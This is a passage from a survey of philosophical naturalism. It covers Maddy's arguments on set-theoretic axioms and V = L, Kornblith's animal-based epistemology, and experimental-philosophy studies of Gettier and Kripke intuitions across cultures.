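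Maddy drew two maxims from this aim in *Naturalism in Mathematics* (1997). Under "Unify", set theorists should seek a single system in which they can model all mathematical objects and structures. Two incompatible set theories would defeat this aim, because an object might exist according to one and not the other. Under "Maximize", set theorists should make this system, in Maddy's words, "as generous as possible". Mathematicians should be free to study any structure that interests them, so their shared foundation should not exclude structures in advance.

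V = L excludes some large cardinals, which are infinite sizes so great that nobody can prove from ZFC that any set has them. Inaccessible cardinals are among the smallest. We cannot reach one by taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Measurable cardinals are much larger, and Dana Scott proved in 1961 that if V = L, there are none. If a measurable cardinal exists, so does zero sharp, a real number that lies outside L. *What is a restrictive theory* uses zero sharp as an example of something that people who accept V = L cannot talk about.

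Anyone who accepts a measurable cardinal has to reject V = L, so both sides exclude something, but supporters of V = L give up more. People who accept a measurable cardinal still have L as part of their universe, and they can keep every theorem that follows from V = L by adding the words "in L". Supporters of V = L cannot recover theorems about measurable cardinals in the same way. The stages of Gödel's construction are numbered by the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite. L is the smallest universe that contains all the ordinals, so it has no smaller universe of this kind inside it where a measurable cardinal might exist.

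Incurvati and Löwe (2016), in *Restrictiveness relative to notions of interpretation*, set out Maddy's formal version of this comparison. One theory strongly maximizes over another if three conditions hold:

- Its supporters can find a suitable model of the other theory inside their own universe, and also have structures that the model lacks.
- Supporters of the other theory cannot do the same in return, even if they add further consistent axioms.
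- The two theories contradict each other.

A theory is restrictive if some consistent theory strongly maximizes over it, and Maddy showed that ZFC with V = L is restrictive. ZFC with V = L contradicts the theory that strongly maximizes over it, so set theorists who want to unify have to choose between the two, and those who want to maximize should reject V = L.

The formal definition misclassifies some theories. Denying that there are inaccessible cardinals looks restrictive, but the definition does not count it as restrictive. People who deny them can consistently add that L contains cardinals that are inaccessible by the standards of L, and so recover a model of the theory they rejected. Maddy knew this and added informal conditions, one of which is that the rival theory must not be a "dud".

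Joel David Hamkins makes a more basic objection in *A multiverse perspective on the axiom of constructibility* (2012). Maddy's comparison counts only models that contain all the ordinals, or all those below some inaccessible cardinal. If smaller models count too, then L has models of exactly the same set theories as V, and supporters of V = L can study measurable cardinals inside such a model. Hamkins thinks Maddy's argument presupposes a single, complete series of ordinals. If every universe is part of a larger one, a universe with a measurable cardinal may be a small part of a universe where V = L holds. So whether V = L is restrictive depends partly on whether there is only one universe of sets, which looks like a philosophical question.

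Maddy also uses "maximize" to distinguish mathematicians from scientists, who prefer to posit no more than they need. Baker disputes this contrast in *Maximizing Principles and Mathematical Methodology* (2004). He argues that the important difference is between foundational and other work, and that this difference exists within both fields. If he is right, mathematics is more continuous with science than Maddy thinks.

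### Why not defer to astrologers?

Soon after Maddy's 1997 book appeared, Gideon Rosen and others objected that if outsiders should not judge mathematicians by foreign standards, an "astrological naturalist" could demand the same respect for astrology, since astrologers have their own methods too.

Maddy answers by distinguishing applied astrology from pure astrology. Applied astrologers make claims about the everyday world, such as what will happen to people born in March, and ordinary scientific methods show that these claims are false. Pure astrologers would talk only about supernatural vibrations that never affect anything physical. Nobody can test such talk, but scientists have no use for it, while they use mathematics all the time. The second philosopher therefore has to understand how mathematics works, but she can leave astrology to psychologists and sociologists.

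In *Mathematical, astrological, and theological naturalism*, Dieterle (1999) replies with a dilemma. If we defer to mathematicians because their work is useful to science, then science is the final authority after all, as Quine thought. If we defer to them for some other reason, then one can claim the same deference for other, unappealing practices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly asks why the usefulness of mathematics in science should make mathematicians, rather than scientists, the judges of which mathematical claims are true.

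Maddy gives a good reason to let set theorists choose their axioms. People who depend on a product have reason not to interfere with the methods that reliably produce it, even if they could not use those methods themselves. But this is not a reason to believe that the axioms are true.

### Thin realism and arealism

Maddy's later work separates accepting an axiom from believing it. She describes two views of what set theorists are doing. According to thin realism, sets exist and the axioms are true of them, but sets have only the properties described in set theory. How set theorists know about sets is then no mystery, because sets are just the things we learn about through set-theoretic methods. According to arealism, sets do not exist and the axioms are not true, but it is still rational to develop the theory as if they were.

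Maddy holds that the two views may be equally respectable scientifically. Both support the same axioms for the same reasons, and she suspects that the choice between them depends more on the theory of truth than on any fact about mathematics. A review of her 2011 book *Defending the Axioms* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her as saying that "all that really matters is the fruitfulness and promise of the mathematics itself".

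In a 2022 essay, Maddy develops the arealist option into what she calls enhanced if-thenism. Ordinary if-thenists say that mathematicians only work out what follows from their assumptions. Maddy adds that much of mathematicians' skill lies in choosing which assumptions to explore, and that they can choose well or badly even if none of the assumptions is true. Mary Leng objected in 2024 that mathematical concepts owe their objectivity to their role in science, which brings back a version of the indispensability argument.

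Arealists can easily answer the astrology objection, since they do not ask anyone to believe set theorists. But they are also closer to Quine than Maddy's criticisms of him suggest, because they agree with him that the higher reaches of set theory do not describe anything real. Their remaining disagreement with Quine is about whether set theorists should restrict their universe of sets as a result.

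### The search for new axioms

Set theorists have made the most progress with large cardinals. Maddy calls ZFC with large cardinals "more or less standard orthodoxy" as a foundation for mathematics. The main success is Woodin cardinals, which settle old questions about the projective sets. These are the sets of real numbers built from simple sets by repeatedly taking projections and complements. If there are enough Woodin cardinals, every uncountable projective set is as large as the set of all real numbers, so no projective set is a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis.

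Set theorists also point to a pattern in the consistency strength of theories. One theory is stronger than another in this sense if its consistency guarantees the other's but not the other way around. Mathematicians can construct artificial pairs of theories that cannot be ranked this way. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), natural theories can all be ranked in a single order, and they converge on the same statements about real numbers as they get stronger. This resembles the agreement between independent lines of evidence that scientists look for, but nobody has precisely defined "natural".

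Large cardinals do not settle the continuum hypothesis, because set theorists can use Cohen's method to make it true or false while preserving the large cardinals. The proposals that would settle it lead to different answers. Woodin hopes to construct an "Ultimate L", which would be as orderly as Gödel's L but have room for all the large cardinals. If V is Ultimate L, the continuum hypothesis is true. Other set theorists favour forcing axioms such as Martin's Maximum, which roughly state that V already contains many of the objects that forcing could add. These imply that there is exactly one size between the integers and the real numbers, so the hypothesis is false.

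In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler strengthened the case against the continuum hypothesis. They proved that a strong form of Martin's Maximum implies an axiom that Woodin had proposed on quite different grounds. Both axioms make the hypothesis false. Until then, set theorists did not know whether the two were compatible. Jeffrey Schatz argued in 2024 that "maximize" also favours Martin's Maximum over Ultimate L.

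Exacting cardinals, which Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke introduced in *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (2024), threaten Woodin's programme more directly. Woodin had studied the sets that we can define using ordinals, and whose members, members of members and so on we can define in the same way. He proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, a kind of large cardinal, the universe of these sets is either very close to V or very far from it, and he conjectured that mathematicians can prove it is close. If there is an exacting cardinal above an extendible one, it is far from V. So if ZFC is consistent with that combination, Woodin's conjecture is false, and so is his conjecture about Ultimate L. Aguilera and colleagues derived the consistency of the combination from that of certain cardinals that contradict the axiom of choice, but nobody knows whether those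 are consistent.

John Steel has proposed a theory of many universes, all with large cardinals, to represent as many natural theories as possible. *Steel's Programme* (2020) raises the possibility that cardinals incompatible with the axiom of choice would do this better. Set theorists who want to maximize might then have to give up choice, one of their standard axioms.

Hamkins does not think that anyone needs to choose. On his multiverse view, there are many equally real universes of sets, and the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. He regards the question as already settled, because set theorists know in great detail how to make the hypothesis true or false. Solomon Feferman also doubted that a new axiom could settle the continuum hypothesis, but because he thought the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers was inherently vague. He thought any way of making the idea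 precise would restrict which sets counted, so they would no longer be arbitrary.

### How much philosophy contributed

The history of the axiom of choice is Maddy's best evidence that philosophical arguments do not decide which axioms mathematicians adopt. The axiom implies that we can choose one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for choosing. In the early twentieth century, the French mathematicians René Baire, Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue objected that a mathematical object exists only if someone can define it. Philosophers still disagree about that principle, but mathematicians adopted the axiom because they needed it in many fields. Without it, for example, they could not prove that every vector space has a basis.

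The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not show philosophy was irrelevant. Mathematicians may have taken a side in the philosophical dispute without waiting for philosophers to settle it. Several set theorists have said they accept the axiom of choice partly because they believe in a single universe of sets that exists whether or not anyone can define its members. The same belief may motivate "unify". If so, the argument against V = L also rests partly on philosophy.

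Neither philosophical argument nor mathematics has settled the continuum hypothesis, and the two sides would disagree about what counted as settling it. If set theorists found an axiom that served their aims well and decided the hypothesis, Maddy would see no need to ask whether there had been a right answer all along. Feferman's view implies that set theorists would only have chosen a new meaning for "set".

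## Studying knowledge by studying animals

Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, looks like an easier subject for naturalists than logic or mathematics, because we can observe people and animals finding things out but can't observe a law of logic or an infinite set. Quine wanted to make epistemology part of psychology. Hilary Kornblith wants to learn what knowledge is from biologists who study animal behaviour.

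### From stimulation to theory

Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, started from the failure of an older project to base science on sense experience. Philosophers had hoped to prove scientific claims from reports of experience, but Hume saw that they could not, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. Philosophers had also hoped to translate scientific claims into the language of experience, logic and set theory. A translation would have shown that talk of physical objects is only a convenient shorthand, though it would not have made the claims certain. Carnap's 1928 attempt came closest. Quine thought holism explained its failure, since a single sentence about a chair usually has no experiential content of its own to translate.

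Quine concluded that philosophers should stop inventing ways to derive science from experience and study how people actually arrive at it. "Why not settle for psychology?" he asked. A human being receives a "meager input", such as patterns of light on the retina, and produces a "torrential output", a description of a three-dimensional world and its history. By studying this process, psychologists could show how far our theories go beyond our evidence. Using psychology to prove that science is sound would be circular, but Quine had given up on such a proof.

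Quine's treatment of observation illustrates the change. Around 1932, members of the Vienna Circle argued about whether the most basic observations concern sense impressions or objects such as red cubes, and found no way to settle the matter. Quine defined an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation. "It is raining" comes close to meeting this definition, while "That is an X-ray tube" does so only among specialists. A linguist could test sentences for this property, but the results would not establish what anyone ought to believe.

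### Samples of knowledge

In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, Kornblith (2002) still asks what knowledge is, but he thinks philosophers were wrong to answer by analysing the concept. He compares them to a rock collector who gathers shiny yellow stones without knowing what they have in common. Empirical work was needed to discover that most of the stones were gold. Gold is a natural kind, a grouping found in nature whose members share properties that support explanation and prediction. Nobody could have discovered the structure of gold by analysing the collector's concept, which may have been crude or partly wrong.

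Kornblith allows investigators to pick out the first samples of knowledge by intuition. They should then study the samples and, as their theory improves, give less weight to judgments made without it. Descartes, for instance, thought knowledge required certainty because he believed nothing less could give the sciences lasting results. Scientists later got lasting results without certainty, and hardly anyone now shares Descartes's intuition. On Kornblith's account, people who find it obvious that knowledge does not require certainty have absorbed a lesson from the history of science.

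Frank Jackson objects that someone who abandons what people take to be central to knowledge has changed the subject. Kornblith replies that words like "gold" refer to whatever kind the samples belong to, even if people's most central beliefs about it are false. Bermúdez (2006) points out in *Knowledge, Naturalism, and Cognitive Ethology* that this reply works only if people agree on the samples. Internalists hold that a person knows something only if she can find good reasons for it by reflecting. Externalists, including Kornblith, think a reliable source is enough, even if she cannot tell that it is reliable. A bird that spots a fox is a clear case of knowledge for an externalist and a doubtful one for many internalists. In *Reply to Bermudez and BonJour*, Kornblith (2006) says he avoids relying on disputed samples. Instead, he tries to show that internalists cannot account for the cases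 they themselves find clear.

### What the plovers and ravens did

Cognitive ethologists study the minds of animals, mostly by watching them in natural surroundings. They often say that animals know things, and Kornblith thinks that describing them this way helps explain their behavior.

Piping plovers are small birds that nest on beaches. When a predator comes near the eggs or chicks, a parent may drag its wing as if injured. Carolyn Ristau had people approach the nests of piping plovers and Wilson's plovers, and recorded how the birds moved and responded. The birds usually moved in a direction that would lead the intruder away from the nest. They also watched the intruder, and might come back and repeat the wing-dragging if the person did not follow. Ristau concluded that a plover wants to lead the intruder away and, within limits, does what is needed to achieve that.

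In another of her experiments, two people in different clothes walked past a nest. One then walked up to it and stood over it. After one to four such visits, the plovers reacted more strongly to that person than to the other, even when both only walked past, 12 to 32 metres from the dunes where the birds were nesting. The birds may have learned to fear someone who came close, or registered that this person knew where the nest was. Ristau does not claim that they have a concept of danger.

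Bernd Heinrich (1995), in *An Experimental Investigation of Insight in Common Ravens (Corvus Corax)*, tested ravens for insight by hanging meat from a perch on a string. Ravens usually solve the task by pulling up a loop of string, standing on it and pulling again until they reach the meat. Heinrich and Bugnyar, in *Testing problem solving in ravens*, repeated the work with controls for fear of the string, competition from dominant birds and learning from others. Their one-year-old ravens first tried several other ways to get the meat, and then five of the six suddenly began pulling it up. Several experienced ravens also solved a version that required pulling the string down.

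A raven may not need insight to pull up meat on a string, because seeing the meat get closer with every pull may be enough to keep it pulling. Other researchers hung strings through a small hole in a board, so that New Caledonian crows could see little of the food's progress, and the crows did much worse. This is a problem for claims about insight, but less of a problem for Kornblith, because a bird that learns by watching the meat rise can still reliably form true beliefs about it.

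### From successful species to knowledge

Kornblith first argues that ethologists need to attribute beliefs and desires to animals. A plover can lead an intruder away by dragging a wing, or it can sit down far from its nest as though incubating eggs. These movements have little in common except what the bird is trying to do.

Beliefs and desires are enough to explain what one bird does on one occasion. If a plover mistakes a jogger for a predator, its false belief explains its distraction display as well as a true one would. Ethologists appeal to knowledge when they ask why a whole species has the capacities that produce such beliefs. Stephens (2016), in *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, quotes Kornblith's answer that the environment places "informational demands on an animal". Plovers that can tell a fox from driftwood raise more chicks, and the chicks inherit the ability.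 A lucky guess might save one nest, but it gives the chicks no ability to inherit. Natural selection therefore favours capacities that reliably produce true beliefs, and Kornblith identifies knowledge with true beliefs produced this way. He considers it a natural kind because its properties support one another. Reliable capacities produce true beliefs, which lead to successful behaviour, which preserves the capacities.

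This explanation depends on selection favouring accuracy. In 1990 Stephen Stich pointed out that selection may favour frequent errors if they do little harm. A plover that flees from ten harmless walkers loses a little time, while one that ignores a single fox may lose its brood. The best alarm system for plovers may therefore produce many false beliefs. Kornblith can answer that the birds also need accurate beliefs about where the nest is and which way the intruder is going, but then how reliable a capacity has to be will depend on how much harm its mistakes do.

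Bermúdez doubts that the explanation needs knowledge at all. Kornblith infers that animals know things from the claim that they process information, but a thermostat processes information too. And if our model were neuroscience instead of ethology, the everyday notions of belief and knowledge might disappear from the theory. Kornblith grants that discoveries in neuroscience could in principle discredit explanations in terms of knowledge, but he sees no reason to expect this, since explanations at different levels need not compete, just as biology doesn't compete with physics.

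Even if knowledge is indispensable to ethologists, it may not be a natural kind. Ecologists can hardly do without the notion of a predator, but spiders and hawks have little in common beyond the way they feed. Horvath (2016), in *Conceptual analysis and natural kinds*, finds several problems with this step of the argument and adds that conceptual analysis could survive even if knowledge is a natural kind. Stephens raises a different difficulty. Other scientists, including cognitive neuroscientists, also use a notion of knowledge in their explanations, and it is not always the same as Kornblith's. He would keep the comparison with natural kinds but not treat ethologists as the final authority on what knowledge is.

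### What animals think others know

Animals also keep track of what others know. In "Knowledge before Belief" (2021), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argued that this ability is more basic than tracking what others believe. Some of their evidence came from rhesus macaques. If a macaque sees a person watch fruit go into a box, it expects the person to look there. In one experiment, the fruit left the box and returned while the person could not see it. Her belief about where it was remained true, but the monkeys no longer seemed to expect her to search there. Phillips and colleagues took this as a sign that monkeys track something more demanding than true belief.

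Hannes Rakoczy and Marina Proft replied in 2022 that apes and young children may track only a simple form of knowledge, roughly who has been in contact with which facts. They think the full concept of knowledge develops together with the concept of belief. Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported in 2025 that three bonobos pointed to hidden food more often, and more quickly, when their human partner had not seen where it was. This is good evidence that apes take a partner's ignorance into account when they communicate, but they could do so by tracking only the simple form of knowledge.

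If Phillips and colleagues are right, the notion of knowledge is much older than philosophy, which fits Kornblith's emphasis on animals. But their studies concern how animals classify one another, while Kornblith wants to know what knowledge is, and macaques could be wrong about that, just as people can be wrong about what gold is.

### Reflection and testimony

People can reflect on whether they have good reasons for their beliefs, which other animals apparently cannot do. Kornblith regards reflection as another way of reaching the same kind of knowledge. Animals with different sense organs also form beliefs in different ways, but we do not conclude that they have different kinds of knowledge.

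Bermúdez thinks the difference goes deeper. He argues that a creature can think about its own thoughts only by thinking about sentences that express them, so reflection requires language. He holds that even a thought of the form "A or B" requires an understanding of how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another. If so, animals can't have many ordinary human beliefs, even unreflective ones. Kornblith answers that young children reason correctly with "or" long before they understand what a truth-value is. He also cites a medieval story about a dog that chases its prey to a fork in the path, sniffs one branch, finds no scent and runs down the other without sniffing. The dog is sensitive to the logic of its situation without thinking about logic.

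The dog example is only an anecdote, but Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues published better evidence in 2025. They gave chimpanzees clues about which of two boxes contained food. The chimpanzees tended to change their choice when a new clue was stronger than the old one, and they took account of information that undermined an earlier clue. Bermúdez had suggested that only creatures capable of reflection would give up a belief because the evidence for it was inadequate. He could still say that the chimpanzees were thinking about boxes and noises rather than evidence.

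Kornblith also questions how much reflection helps people. In one experiment, participants chose between identical products and tended to prefer those on the right. When asked why, they said their choice was better made. Reflection left them with the same mistaken belief and more confidence in it. The internalist Laurence BonJour replied that more careful reflection, given enough time, would expose the invented reasons. Kornblith finds no support for this in the experiments, and notes that an internalist must count the beliefs as justified until the mistake is discovered. The results show that reflection is a poor guide to why we believe things. They are weaker evidence against reflection in general, since the psychologists who discovered the effect also had to reflect on whether their evidence was good enough.

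Testimony is harder to fit into this approach. In 1990 Edward Craig proposed that people developed the concept of knowledge because they needed to identify good informants. Hanson (2010) contrasts Craig, who emphasizes inquiry and sharing information, with Kornblith, who emphasizes what humans have in common with animals. Kornblith can treat testimony as one more reliable source of true beliefs. But people who depend on informants need ways to tell which ones to trust, and a theory that begins with solitary plovers may miss what we use the concept of knowledge for.

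### What we ought to believe

In "What Is 'Naturalized Epistemology'?" (1988), Jaegwon Kim objected that Quine had abandoned the normative part of epistemology. Traditional epistemologists ask what we have good reason to believe, whereas Quine asks how stimulation causes belief. But a blow to the head may cause a belief without giving us any reason to hold it. Kim added that norms are unavoidable even in psychology, because we cannot work out what people believe without assuming that they are largely rational.

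Quine had answered a similar complaint in 1986 by calling normative epistemology a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". Engineers use physics to tell people how to build a bridge that stands. Similarly, because scientists have found that information about the world reaches us only through our senses, anyone who wants true beliefs should distrust fortune-tellers. *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* points out that Quine pursued normative questions throughout his career, but that these do not look like questions for psychologists.

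Engineering advice applies only to people who share its goal. Stich argued that we should judge ways of thinking by whatever we happen to value, which need not include truth. Kornblith replies that people who want anything need to know how to get it. Even someone who cares only about happiness has to work out which ways of thinking will make her happy, and she needs accurate beliefs to do that. On this view, epistemic norms depend on having desires, but they apply to every creature that has them.

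This is a good reason to want reliable ways of forming beliefs, but it does not cover every belief. In 2003, Thomas Kelly gave the example of someone who does not want to know how a film ends but overhears the ending. That person has good reason to believe it, although the belief serves none of their desires and frustrates one. Kornblith could say that a mind that ignored unwelcome evidence would serve the person badly in general, but that explains why they should have a mind that responds to such evidence, not why they have a reason to believe this particular thing. Kornblith has also pointed out that it is no clearer how an a priori investigation would explain such reasons.

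## Testing philosophers' intuitions by experiment

Kornblith gave up conceptual analysis, but many epistemologists still test theories of knowledge against intuitions about imaginary cases. Since 2001, experimental philosophers have tested whether other people share these intuitions by giving the cases to students, passers-by and volunteers around the world. Their early results suggested that intuitions about knowledge differ greatly between cultures, but later studies did not replicate the best-known of those results.

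### The stolen Buick

Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief is true and he has good reason to hold it, but most philosophers judge that it isn't knowledge, because he is right only by luck.

Philosophers call stories like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963. (The story of the stopped clock is also a Gettier case.) Most epistemologists soon gave up the theory that knowledge is justified true belief and used more cases to test its replacements. One proposal was that knowledge can't rely on a false belief. This gives the right answer about Bob, who relied on the false belief that Jill still had the Buick. But suppose a driver sees a barn and believes it is a barn,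 unaware that the area is full of convincing barn fronts with nothing behind them. She hasn't relied on a false belief, yet many philosophers judge that she doesn't know. Epistemologists thus use intuitions to test theories, much as scientists use observations.

### The first experiment and its replications

For *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave the Buick story to undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey and asked whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes". They expected a cultural difference because psychologists had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. Bob's situation is similar to ordinary knowledge, but the belief that led him to his conclusion is false.

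| Students' background | Really knows | Only believes |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 17 | 49 |
| East Asian | 13 | 10 |
| Indian subcontinent | 14 | 9 |

About 74% of the Western students gave the usual philosophical answer, compared with 43% of the East Asian students and 39% of those with roots in the Indian subcontinent.

Responses to another story differed by education. In it, a man believes, on good evidence, that nicotine without smoking does not cause cancer. Tobacco companies could have faked the evidence, but they didn't. The researchers gave this story to adults they approached on the street. Of those who had been to college, 29 out of 35 said that the man only believes this and does not know it, compared with 12 out of 24 of those who had not.

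The Buick story result came from very small groups, and other researchers soon doubted it. Jennifer Nagel and colleagues gave the story to people in Canada, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated the study mainly in Britain. Most East Asians in both studies denied that Bob knows. But Nagel's participants had already read 16 other stories and could also answer that this one was unclear, and Seyedsayamdost changed the makes of car in one version.

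Kim and Yuan (2015), in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, kept the original wording and questioned students in person at Yale. Of 82 East Asian students, 85.4% said that Bob only believes, as did 86.2% of 58 white students. East Asian students whose first language was not English answered almost the same way as the rest. This is some evidence that the agreement did not come only from growing up in America, although these students had all chosen to study there.

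### Asking in other languages

All these studies used English. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, translated two Gettier stories into Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese, and gave them to people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. In one story, Paul's wife is late getting home, and a hospital tells him it has admitted a woman with her name after a car crash. The patient is someone else, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital, so Paul's belief that she is in hospital is true.

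The researchers recruited 521 people but based their main analysis on 245. They excluded people who failed basic checks, and anyone who thought a character in one of the stories had an unjustified belief, since that person would not be considering a justified true belief. The overall pattern was similar when they included the second group.

The researchers asked about knowledge in two ways. One question offered a choice between "knows" and "doesn't know". Most Americans, Brazilians and Japanese chose "doesn't know", but around two thirds of the Bengali speakers chose "knows". The other question offered a choice between "knows" and "feels like she knows" but "doesn't actually know". Between 65% and 95% then denied knowledge, depending on the country and the story, and the differences between countries were not significant.

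Machery and colleagues suggest that the usual Bengali verb for "know" can also mean something closer to "believe". The second question might have encouraged people to deny knowledge by suggesting a reason to do so. But far fewer people denied knowledge in an ordinary case where a man looks at a red table in good light, so the wording cannot explain the whole result.

Machery and 46 colleagues (2017), in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, extended the work to 24 sites in 23 countries, with 17 languages and 2,230 participants, and again found that people widely shared the intuition. Historical evidence also suggests that it is not peculiar to modern Western philosophers. Nagel points out in *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions* that Indian philosophers such as Dharmottara appealed to judgments about cases too. In one of Dharmottara's examples, from the eighth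 century, someone mistakes a cloud of insects for smoke and concludes that there is a fire. There is a fire, which people have just lit to roast the meat that attracted the insects.

Not everyone shares the intuition, and people who do well on a test of reflective thinking are more likely to have it. One question on the test is about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In 2025 Nick Byrd again found that people with higher scores were more likely to say that the person in a Gettier case lacks knowledge. But taking the test first did not change people's answers to the philosophical questions, so it is unclear whether reflecting more leads people to have the intuition.

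### Who "Gödel" refers to

Intuitions about names vary more. In 1970 Kripke used an imaginary case to attack descriptivism, the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Many people have heard only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose an unknown man called Schmidt really proved it and Gödel stole his manuscript. Descriptivism implies that when these people say "Gödel", they are talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought they are clearly still talking about Gödel, and most philosophers agreed. On his causal-historical view, a name refers to the person who was originally given it, and later speakers learn it from earlier ones.

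In 2004 Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave versions of the story, in English, to 31 Western students at Rutgers and 41 Chinese students in Hong Kong. The Western students agreed with Kripke about 57% of the time and the Chinese students about 32%. The groups did not differ significantly on another of Kripke's examples, in which the description associated with a name fits nobody.

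Noah van Dongen and colleagues later combined many such studies in a meta-analysis, and Knobe reanalysed their data in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021). In studies of the Gödel story, slightly more than half of Western participants and slightly less than half of Asian participants agreed with Kripke. The difference is real, but much smaller than it looked in 2004. When Knobe combined all the stories about names, 56% of Western participants and 45% of Asian participants agreed with Kripke, although in some stories Asian participants agreed more often. People from different cultures may therefore be reacting to something specific to the Gödel story, such as who deserves credit for a discovery.

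Participants also disagreed within each culture. If Kripke is right, almost half of the Western participants were wrong about a name in their own language. But people may use names correctly even if they are bad at saying what names refer to, just as they can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot tested this in 2018 by getting people to use a name instead of asking them what it referred to, and the participants used it as Kripke's view predicts. To a naturalist, how people use names looks like better evidence about reference than anyone's intuitions, including Kripke's.

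### Do intuitions vary?

Florian Cova and colleagues tested the reliability of experimental philosophy as a whole. They chose a representative sample of 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, and 20 teams in eight countries tried to repeat them. In 2018 they reported that about 70% of the findings had replicated, compared with fewer than 40% in a similar project in psychology three years earlier. The few studies of demographic differences replicated less often. Three failed, including the 2004 study of "Gödel", though other researchers have replicated that one, even with children. In one of the three, the original researchers had found no difference and the new team found one.

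Knobe admits that he had expected experiments to reveal large differences between groups. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), he cites 30 studies, with 12,696 participants in total, as evidence that intuitions vary much less than he had thought. Toni Adleberg and colleagues, for example, tested 14 cases in which researchers had suspected a difference between men and women, and found a difference in only one.

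Individuals can disagree a great deal even when groups give similar answers overall. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues asked people in many countries whether anyone could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything. About 47% said yes and 53% said no, and the proportions did not differ significantly between regions of the world. If the question has a single right answer, at least 47% of the participants must be wrong, and their culture doesn't explain why.

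Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. They compiled a long table of studies he left out, including one with 3,000 participants in which Chinese and Western people responded differently to moral dilemmas. Some of the studies in the table concern personality, or differences between philosophers and other academics, and Knobe accepts that intuitions vary with personality. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, he replies that even the studies in their table show surprising similarity.

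The dispute is partly about how large a difference has to be to matter. A study with thousands of participants can detect a difference of a few percentage points. Stich and Machery can count such a difference as evidence of variation, while Knobe can point out that most people in both groups gave the same answer. Small differences are a reason for caution, but they do not support the early view that cultures have quite different concepts of knowledge.

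### From variation to distrust

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery argues that philosophers should suspend judgment about many of the hypothetical cases they rely on. People's judgments about these cases vary with their culture, age and personality, and with the cases' order or wording. These factors have no bearing on whether, for example, a character in a case knows something, so judgments that depend on them are unreliable.

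Machery directs this distrust at judgments about philosophers' stories, rather than at all judgments about knowledge, because the stories are often strange and separate things that usually go together. In everyday life, people who have a justified true belief nearly always have knowledge as well, so they get little practice at telling the two apart. Jonathan Weinberg objects to relying on intuitions even if they are usually right, because he thinks philosophers have no way of telling when their intuitions have failed. By contrast, we can use a thermometer that sometimes fails if we can tell when it has failed.

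Both arguments depend on how much intuitions vary. The Buick story was once one of the main examples of variation, but it now gives little reason to distrust intuitions. The case for distrust is stronger for intuitions about names, where people disagree within every culture researchers have studied, and about some moral dilemmas.

Ernest Sosa objects that people who give different answers may not be answering the same question, because readers fill in details that a story leaves out. Readers who assume that friends always mention a stolen car may think that Bob had better evidence than other readers think he had. This could explain some of the variation, but it also means that philosophers cannot take agreement at face value if they do not know how readers have filled in the story.

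According to the expertise defence, the intuitions of students and passers-by do not matter much because philosophers have learned to think carefully about cases, just as physicists do not need the public to check their results. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this defence in 2012 with 324 professional philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. Some questions were about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person, or pushes a man in front of it. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly. The order of the cases influenced philosophers about as much as everyone else, and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed.

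In a second study, in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects, and philosophers who said they were experts on the issue were just as susceptible. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found in 2022 that professional ethicists were slightly less prone than other people to some of the five biases they tested, but were not immune.

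These experiments concern moral judgments, so philosophers might still be experts about knowledge. In 2020 Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman compared 204 philosophers with 1,581 academics from seven other fields and 336 people outside universities. In some Gettier cases the philosophers said that the character lacked knowledge, while the other groups said the character had it. Reminding participants that a character could be mistaken made the non-philosophers much less willing to say the character knew something, but did not affect the philosophers.

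The steadiness of philosophers' intuitions could be a sign of skill. It could also arise because philosophy students learn to agree with their teachers or leave the subject, as Weinberg and colleagues suspected in 2001. Chess players improve partly because they lose games when they play badly. Epistemologists don't get similar feedback, because they never find out independently whether a character in a thought experiment, such as Bob, has knowledge.

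Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch argue that philosophers rely on arguments rather than intuitions, so experiments on intuitions do not test their methods. Gettier, for example, argued that his characters lacked knowledge because what made their beliefs true was unconnected with their reasons for holding them. Deutsch holds that readers should ask whether this is a good reason to deny that the characters had knowledge, and that surveys cannot settle that question.

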